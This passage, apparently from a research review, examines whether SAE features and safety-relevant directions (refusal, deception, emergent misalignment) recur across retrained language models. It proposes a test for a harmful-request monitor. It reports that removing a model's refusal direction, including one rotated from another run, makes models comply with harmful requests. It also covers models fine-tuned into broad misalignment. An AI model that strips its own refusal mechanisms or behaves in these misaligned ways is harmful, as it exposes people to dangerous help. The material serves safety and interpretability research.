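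The disagreement was greatest for infrequent words, and greater for content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) than for words such as "the" and "of". Requests about weapons or fraud depend heavily on infrequent content words, so the features a safety monitor needs could be among the less repeatable ones. This is only a possibility, because two runs can predict different words while still representing the same concept.

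### What RSA and tRSA gain and lose

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect RSA or topological RSA (tRSA), so a researcher can compare two runs without estimating a rotation, which has 130,816 free parameters in 512 dimensions. The layers can also have different widths. When tRSA uses ranked distances, it tolerates some stretches, which a Procrustes rotation can't undo. McCann computed neither score, so it is unclear whether tRSA would find more agreement than RSA between these runs.

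However, neither method shows where a feature has moved. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) makes the same point about CKA, which it uses to compare 435 pairs of runs from 30 seeds. Runs A and C have identical RDMs, so the RDMs alone don't show that the harm direction has moved from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6). Without knowing the new direction, a researcher can't apply the old detector to the new run, or remove the feature there to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

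This may matter little to the researcher with the harmful-request monitor, who can easily fit a new probe to the retrained model with labelled prompts and no rotation. A rotation is more useful for features without labels, such as an SAE direction that nobody has named. The researcher can rotate that direction into the new run and check whether it activates on the same text. Judging by McCann's correlations, many features in Pythia-70M would match only roughly.

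## Sparse autoencoders retrained on the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose measured how much the features differ. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

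An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a dictionary direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of direction, they found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the overlap was the 42% mentioned in the previous section, and 30% for a pair of larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

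They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatically generated explanation predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some features that another would find. An incomplete list of features can't guarantee, for example, that a model never lies, which some researchers have hoped to verify with a complete list.

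### How often a feature reappears

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, enough to estimate how reliably each feature recurs. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each token (here 64) and set the rest to zero. Again, only the starting weights differed.

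The researchers chose one SAE as an anchor and searched the other *N* = 95 for the closest match to each of its dictionary directions. The reappearance rate of anchor feature *i* is

*p̂ᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σₖ **1**[maxⱼ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7],

where *eᵢ* is the feature's direction, *eⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁾ is direction *j* in SAE *k*, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a feature's closest matches in five other SAEs have cosines of 0.95, 0.81, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.31. Three of them reach 0.7, so the reappearance rate is 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 would raise it to 0.8. Chance matches would fall far below either threshold, with cosines of only about 0.14.

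On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were spread thinly between these extremes.

An average rate of 0.75 means that a typical pair of these SAEs shares 75% of its features, compared with 42% for the pair on Pythia. The size of the Pythia SAEs could explain the gap, since they were twice as large and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less. So could their criterion, which also required the encoder directions to match. One-to-one pairing probably isn't the reason, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained nearly the same matches when they used it.

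### What stable and unstable features respond to

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatically generated explanations for unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as words starting with "Div", while those for stable features more often described a phrase, such as "no longer", or a grammatical role. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

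To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features from the reconstructions in separate tests. They measured the loss of explained variance and how much GPT-2's next-word predictions worsened when it was given the reduced reconstructions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than compensates for the difference in frequency (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%). Removing stable features still worsened both measures far more.

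But these are averages over ordinary web text, so a low average effect is a weak reason to ignore an unstable feature. A feature for requests about weapons, for example, would rarely be active in such text, so removing it would barely change the average, even if the feature were useful to a safety monitor.

### The same plane with different axes

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it differently.

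Suppose some of a layer's activations lie in a plane and spread evenly in every direction. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane. SAE 1 learns three directions 120° apart, and SAE 2 learns the same arrangement turned by 60°.

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE 1** | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
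| **SAE 2** | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Each direction is 60° from its closest counterparts in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as a match. Both SAEs can still reconstruct every point in the plane, so the plane is reproducible even though the individual feature directions are not. For example, SAE 1 produces the point (1, 0) with its first feature alone, while SAE 2 adds its first and third features.

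If harmful requests push activations towards (1, 0), SAE 1 has a harm feature, while SAE 2 has two features that are both active on harmful requests. If most activations in the plane lay along (1, 0), the pressure for sparsity would favour SAE 1, because it needs only one feature to represent them. When the activations are spread evenly, neither arrangement has an advantage, and the starting weights determine which one training produces.

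Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the GPT-2 SAEs. They took the subspace that best fits the unstable features of one SAE and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lies inside it:

‖*PX*‖² / ‖*X*‖².

Here the columns of *X* are the second SAE's unstable directions, and *P* projects them onto the first SAE's subspace. That subspace fit the second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as a subspace computed from those features.

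This is good evidence of shared structure, but the real subspaces are far larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they spread over) of about 500, or 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of that size would capture 65% of the total on average, so agreement between much smaller subspaces is more informative.

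The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features from the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The subspaces the SAEs learned for those 20 were still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Crowding features into a plane can therefore make them unstable. But a free choice of axes doesn't fully explain the result, even in this artificial case. If each SAE had learned 20 directions scattered at random around the plane, nearly every direction would have had a match within 45° in another SAE. A rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

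### The effect of SAE design and training data

Instability varies with the type of SAE. The table compares four types on the same GPT-2 layer, at similar sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

| SAE type | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
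| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The standard SAE, which uses the penalty on total strength described in the first section, was the most repeatable but gave the worst reconstructions. Longer training made TopK SAEs more repeatable, but their unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable share also varied by network and layer. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2 2B and 47% for a large SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M.

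In a 2025 paper also called *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones and reported a consistency of 0.80 on language-model activations. Their score is the average cosine similarity between features paired one-to-one, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features recur. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. Nobody has fully explained why the studies rank TopK and standard SAEs differently. One possible reason, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes*, is that the SAEs had different shares of dead features, which are never active.

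Song's team also cites a theorem that all SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must learn the same features, provided that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation. The three directions in the plane violate this condition for combinations of two features, because they add up to zero, so the sum of the first two equals −1 times the third. The theorem also requires *k* × C(*F*, *k*)² suitable activations, where *F* is the number of features and C(*F*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. This number exceeds 10³⁶⁰ for the GPT-2 SAEs, so the theorem gives little assurance about SAEs trained on real language models.

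Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

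Even that may overstate how well independent seeds would agree. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. The examples also show why a strict threshold is useful, since one moderately aligned pair links a feature for medical words to one for mathematical and code formatting.

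### Plausible explanations from untrained networks

An SAE feature can have a convincing explanation without reflecting anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of various sizes with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, then used it to judge which marked words in other examples had activated the feature. For the larger Pythia models, the explanations scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

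A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find features for individual words. Consistent with this, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, didn't become broader in deeper layers. When Heap and colleagues removed information about word identity by giving each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell close to chance.

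The rate at which features reappear across SAE seeds distinguishes trained from untrained networks much better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, although explanations could still score highly. A feature that recurs across SAE seeds is therefore more credible than one that only has a high-scoring explanation.

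SAE features that recur tend to be closer to the true features, but recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is real. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this on data with known features and found a correlation of 0.625 between a feature's recurrence and its closeness to a true feature. Recurrence therefore accounted for about 39% of the variance in closeness.

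### Pooling across seeds and anchoring to data

If each SAE finds only some of the features, combining several could recover more. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) average the reconstructions of *J* SAEs, which is equivalent to using one large SAE that contains all *J* dictionaries, with every feature strength divided by *J*. They report better reconstruction and stability than with a single SAE that has the same total number of features.

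Pooling also makes it more likely that a search will find a particular feature. If a feature appears in a share *p* of SAEs, the chance that at least one of *J* independent SAEs contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴶ.

With *p* = 0.5, five SAEs give a 97% chance. With *p* = 0.05, even ten give only 40%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features more selectively. They removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. Its benchmark results were mixed but close to the ordinary SAE's. But because this method discards features that seldom recur, a researcher searching for a rare feature, such as one for dangerous requests, would do better to keep the whole pool.

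Another proposal is to tie the dictionary to the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each dictionary direction to stay close to a weighted average of typical activations:

*dᵢ* = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼcⱼ* + *λᵢ*.

The *cⱼ* are the centres of activation clusters, the weights *wᵢⱼ* are non-negative and sum to 1, and *λᵢ* is a small correction. On DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

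Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from the starting point. The anchored SAEs all began with the same cluster centres as their dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training. To separate the effect of anchoring from that of the shared starting dictionary, they also trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the same dictionary. The table shows the average distance between matched features (one minus the cosine), so lower values mean better agreement.

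| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Anchored, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When SAEs shared a starting point, ordinary ones agreed with each other better than anchored ones did. In a test on Pythia-160M, anchored SAEs with different random starts were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. These tests covered only one class of images and one layer of a language model, and anchoring might work better with other settings. But they show that the original comparison couldn't separate the effects of anchoring and the shared start.

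Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which SAEs with different starts move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features, because SAEs that start alike may agree for that reason alone. This can also affect published collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so matches between them may come partly from that shared start.

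The same two authors propose a remedy of their own. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require each feature's encoder direction *u* and dictionary direction *d* to satisfy *u·d* = 1. Training adjusts an unrestricted vector *a* and computes

*u* = *a* + ((1 − *a·d*) / ‖*d*‖²) *d*.

Taking the product with *d* gives *a·d* + 1 − *a·d* = 1, so the condition always holds. On Gemma-2 2B, enforcing it improved agreement between seeds for both standard and TopK SAEs. It also improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features. The tests covered only two language models.

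### When a second SAE lacks a feature

Suppose the researcher with the monitor finds a feature for dangerous requests in one SAE but not in a second SAE trained on the same activations. The researcher can infer little about the network from the feature's absence, since the network hasn't changed. The first SAE's feature would still flag the same requests, but the researcher has lost a reason to treat it as a basic unit of the network's computation.

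The researcher can find out what happened by training a linear probe on the second SAE's feature strengths. If a few features together separate dangerous requests from safe ones, the second SAE has probably split the direction among them, as in the plane. If this probe fails but a probe on the original activations succeeds, the second SAE has left the information out of its features.

The same problem arises when a researcher trains one SAE on each of two separately trained networks, aligns the networks, and compares the SAEs' features. Suppose 70% of the features match. If two SAEs trained on the same network match on only 75% of their features, then 25 of the 30 percentage points of mismatch would have appeared even if the network had stayed the same.

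## Safety-relevant directions after retraining

Researchers can look for a single concept without an SAE. For refusal, they usually subtract a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, at one layer and one token position. The difference is the refusal direction. Removing it makes many chat models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Researchers have found similar directions for deception and for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated topics.

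Of these, only refusal appears to have a published test across pretraining seeds. The other studies vary the fine-tuning data or the probe setup, which is a much easier test.

### Refusal across pretraining runs

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, with three seeds for each of 25 data mixes. They gave two copies of each pretrained model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. For each prompt, they calculated the share of a model's responses that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares across prompts for every pair of models, correcting for sampling noise.

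| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run (only the safety-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| The same data mix (the pretraining seed differs too) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining seed, and changing the data as well adds little. Even 0.811 overstates the agreement, because all the models refuse the most blatant requests and fail on the strongest attacks. For one group of prompts, Chang and colleagues could subtract the general difficulty of each request and strength of each attack. The correlation between pretraining runs on the same data then averaged only 0.42. Their automatic judge counted many refusals as compliance, but hand labels on four models also showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

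They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. After safety training, models from these reruns correlated with each other and with the original's at 0.844 on average, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Parallel computation on GPUs isn't perfectly repeatable, and small numerical differences can grow during training. A developer who reruns a recipe with the old seed should therefore treat the result as a new run.

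### Removing another run's refusal direction

Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions in models from three pretraining runs on one data mix, each with four safety-training seeds. The directions had an average cosine of 0.947 between models from the same pretraining run and −0.021 between models from different runs. The near-zero value is what one would expect if the runs were randomly rotated relative to each other, like McCann's.

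Estimation noise can't explain a cosine near zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) re-estimates refusal directions within one model from fresh samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and the cosines between estimates are typically 0.95 or higher. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also resamples only the probe's data and reports cosines above 0.9 in three model families, except in some layers of one family, where they fall to between 0.7 and 0.8.

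Chang and colleagues then removed directions and measured *v*, the share of plainly harmful requests that a model did not refuse. Removing a model's own direction raised *v* from between 22% and 30% to between 80% and 98%. For a direction from elsewhere, they computed the relative rise,

*T* = (*v*_other − *v*_before) / (*v*_own − *v*_before),

which is 1 if the other direction works as well as the model's own and 0 if it does nothing.

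| Direction removed | Mean relative rise |
|---|---|
| From the same pretraining run, different safety-training seed | 1.007 |
| From another pretraining run, unrotated | 0.003 |
| From another pretraining run, after a Procrustes rotation | 0.903 |
| The same, with the rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 |

Chang and colleagues had decided in advance to count a transfer as successful if *T* was at least 0.5 and exceeded the mismatched rotation's *T* by at least 0.3. The rotated direction passed in 11 of the 12 models. In the remaining model, it raised *v* from 30% to about 58%, compared with 95% for the model's own direction. The unrotated directions had no effect, whereas McCann found oversized effects for unrotated steering directions.

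This is the best evidence so far that a safety-relevant direction recurs across pretraining seeds, but it has gaps. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Without those tokens, the rotated direction's cosine with the model's own direction fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 for the models of one pretraining run. The relative rise also didn't track the cosine, since some directions with a cosine of about 0.5 worked better than others above 0.9. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transfer the direction to a second model, but that they haven't shown it to be that model's own direction.

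### What a rotation can and can't prove

The idea of using a rotation here comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), in which Bosco and Srinivasan compared different architectures instead of seeds. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention. The rotated probe had an AUC of 1.00. On a difficult held-out category, its AUC was 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts reduced the AUC to 0.33.

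Bosco and Srinivasan are only partly right to argue that a flexible map might construct the second model's refusal direction from nothing, while a rotation can't. A rotation can't stretch the space, but it can always turn one direction onto another, and the harmful and harmless prompts in the fitting data determine which two it lines up.

Suppose that half the fitting prompts are harmful, and that the class averages are at +*m* and −*m* in run A and at +*m′* and −*m′* in run B. The matrix that determines the Procrustes rotation is then

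*XᵀY* = *n m m′ᵀ* + (agreement within the classes),

where *n* is the number of prompts. If the first term is large, the rotation turns *m* almost exactly onto *m′*, which is run B's own harm direction. Pairing each harmful prompt with a *different* harmful prompt would leave that term unchanged. A successful transfer might therefore show only that both runs separate the two classes, which a fresh probe in each run would show more simply. Mixing up prompts across the classes removes the first term as well, so it doesn't rule this out.

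Both teams fitted their rotations on harmful and harmless prompts. Fitting them on text unrelated to harm would be a stronger test, though the choice of prompts doesn't make their results wrong.

### The same direction with different scores

Models from two pretraining runs can use a refusal direction in the same way but refuse different requests. Chang and colleagues tested this by shifting a model's activation along its own refusal direction, by one amount per prompt, to give each prompt the same standardised score it had in another pretraining run. They applied the shift at the last token of the prompt in layer 13 and at each token of the response. This closed 49% of the distance between the two runs' refusal patterns, where 100% would make them as similar as those of two models from the same pretraining run. Giving the scores to the wrong prompts moved the patterns further apart.

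Even if the harmful-request direction recurs after retraining, a monitor based on it may catch different requests. The position also matters. At a token position in layer 11, removing the direction at least doubled the non-refusal rate in 10 of the 12 models, but copying the scores there closed only 3% of the distance.

Another result shows that a confound can produce near-perfect recurrence. Chang and colleagues computed a separate harm direction at the last token of each instruction. In 21 of the 25 data mixes, scores along it had an average correlation of about 0.99 between pretraining runs. But the direction mostly tracked how the instruction ended. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in scores. Among the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

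Cosines can also mislead because models with similar values can behave very differently. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows the refusal direction of Mistral-7B through three rounds of further training. After plain fine-tuning, its cosine with the original direction was 0.737 and the model refused 15% of the time. After one method that replays earlier data, the cosine was 0.718 and the model refused 99% of the time. This comparison varied the fine-tuning method. The paper also repeats one task order with three fine-tuning seeds, but for these it reports behaviour and the effect of removing the direction, not cosines.

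### Deception probes depend mostly on their instructions

Published figures on deception probes measure how the probe's set-up affects its performance. Researchers often train these probes by giving a model the same true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varies this instruction pair, the layer, the training statements and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training statements 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

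This evidence shows that anyone comparing deception probes across seeds has to keep the instructions fixed, or they could easily mistake the effects of different instructions for differences between training runs. It doesn't show whether a deception direction would survive retraining.

### Misalignment directions within one base model

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with emergent misalignment converge on similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, even when their fine-tuning data cover different topics. The models came from the same base model, so the experiment varied the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining.

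In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between directions depends on the format of the data. On one base model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. On another base model, rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the cosine with the original advice's direction to 0.46.

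They also tested the effect on behaviour in one model fine-tuned on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If a change of format can have this effect within one base model, it seems unsafe to assume the direction would survive a new pretraining run.

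Fine-tuned models may agree partly because they amplify something their base model already contains. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had shifted in a shared direction, with an agreement score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Before looking at any fine-tuned model, Nadaf had extracted a small subspace from the base model by comparing its activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with those on prompts that described the speaker as careful.

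Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% over three fine-tuning seeds. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have removed more than misalignment. Still, the result suggests that the fine-tuned models agree because they share a base model. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about a base model pretrained from another seed.

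Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked 368 attention heads in each of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three models, whereas random rankings would share about 0.001 heads on average (5³/368²). Restoring each model's top five heads to their base behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, and by less in the other two. But all three models started from identical weights and used the same fine-tuning seed. Haseeb and Tahir say that recurrence across independent seeds remains untested.

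### The Model Organism Lottery

Safety researchers often test their tools on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether success on one model organism carries over to another with the same flaw. They trained 61 organisms from two base models of about 1 billion parameters, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

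The researchers used seven training methods to instill each quirk. Some used example conversations, some used documents that took the quirk for granted, and others used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The most realistic method added the quirk to the preference data used in the base model's ordinary post-training. A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until almost all versions of an organism showed its quirk at nearly the same rate. They also trained 96 "students" on the outputs of these organisms or of models prompted to show the quirk, always starting from the other base model.

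They then applied four interpretability tools. One was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator who didn't know the quirk could identify it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within ordinary post-training | 10.8% |
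| Student, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Student of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

No simple rule predicted which organisms would be easy. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made it more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model.

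The seed mattered much less. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake-baking organisms with two more data orders and found little variation between the three versions. They didn't have the resources to repeat this for the other quirks. The seeds varied only the fine-tuning. The tools also mostly did poorly on the cake-baking quirk, so the scores had little room to vary.

So a tool such as the researcher's monitor can work on every seed of one recipe and fail when the recipe changes. The tools may have missed a feature that is still there, since all these models still had the quirk and something inside them must produce it.

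### A test for one feature

The procedure below is inferred from the combined results of these studies. It is not an established protocol, and none of the studies runs every check in it. Suppose the researcher has found a harmful-request direction in run A and wants to know how often it would recur if the developer retrained the model with the same recipe.

The researcher should write down the pass marks before looking at any new run. RSA or tRSA on ordinary text can then suggest which layer of each new run corresponds to run A's. This is only a starting point, since mechanisms can move between layers. Chang and colleagues found that even the most widely suitable combination of layer and token position met their selection rules in only five of the 12 models. The researcher should therefore search the neighbouring layers too, using some prompts to choose a layer and the rest to score it.

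The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in harmfulness. Both prompts in a pair need the same length and the same last token, or the probe may learn to detect those features instead of harm. Across the set, alarming wording and refusal should also vary independently of harm.

Training a new probe on each run shows whether the information is present. For each held-out pair, the researcher checks whether the harmful prompt scores higher. With 50 pairs, guessing gets 32 or more right about 3% of the time. If the researcher takes the best of 12 layers, the pass mark has to rise to 35 to keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. Shuffling the labels within pairs and repeating the search across all 12 layers gives a more exact threshold. The researcher should also run the search on untrained networks. If a probe does equally well there, the words alone can separate the prompts,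 and the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what training produced.

Next, the researcher fits a Procrustes rotation on neutral text, leaving out the template tokens, and applies run A's unchanged probe to the new run. A rotation fitted on mismatched texts serves as the baseline. If the layers differ by a stretch as well as a rotation, the rotated probe may fail where a newly trained one succeeds. This step therefore tests whether run A's probe can be reused, not whether the new run contains the information.

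Finally, the researcher removes the direction in each run and, separately, adds it on harmless prompts. Both the run's own direction and the one rotated from run A should change refusals far more than random directions of the same size, without making unrelated answers incoherent. Small interventions are useful because full removal pushed most models close to 100% in Chang's experiment, and at that level a poorly aligned direction can look as good as a well-aligned one.

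### How many runs the test needs

Let *p* be the chance that a new run passes. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would still happen 5% of the time:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| New runs, all passing | Lower bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
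| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A feature could therefore pass in three runs out of three and still be missing from most runs. A single failure in ten runs also lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

Run A doesn't count towards *n*, because the researcher chose the feature after seeing it there. Models from the same pretraining run don't count separately either. Chang's 12 models would give a bound of 78% if they were independent and had all passed, but they came from three pretraining runs, which can support a bound of at most 37%. Van der Wal and colleagues released nine extra seeds at each of five small Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Nine seeds could support a bound of 72%, but these models would need safety training before anyone could test refusal.

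The bound for a transferred probe applies only to agreement with run A. Shi and colleagues define reliability as how often any two runs agree. Estimating that requires pairs that share no runs, so ten comparisons take 20 runs.

Pretraining a large model 29 times would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models at about 15,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 29 runs would take about 435,000 GPU-hours. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less compute, but then the bound applies only to fine-tunes of the one base model used.

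### When the layer test and the feature test disagree

The layer test measures overall similarity, so it shouldn't overrule a direct test of the feature. Removing one feature from an otherwise identical layer can leave an RDM correlation of 0.97, so if the layers match but the feature test fails, the match is no reason to think the feature is there. The researcher's conclusion should depend on which part of the feature test failed.

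| Result in the new run | Most likely reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe works, rotated probe fails | The information recurs, but the rotation doesn't carry the old probe over | Use the fresh probe |
| Linear probe fails, nonlinear probe works | The run represents harm in a different form | Don't count it as the same direction |
| Probes work, removing the direction does nothing | The run doesn't use the direction, or has a second copy of the information | Use it for monitoring only |
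| All probes fail in every layer | The feature is missing, or too weak for these prompts to reveal | Count the run as a failure, then try more prompts |

If the feature test passes but the layers don't match, the feature has recurred in a layer that is otherwise organised differently. The low layer score doesn't rule out the feature, but it is a reason to check the prompts again, because a confound such as the last token can also pass the test in nearly every run. If the feature also passes on new prompts without the confound, the researcher can count the run as a success for this feature, but shouldn't assume that other features from the same layer of run A have recurred.
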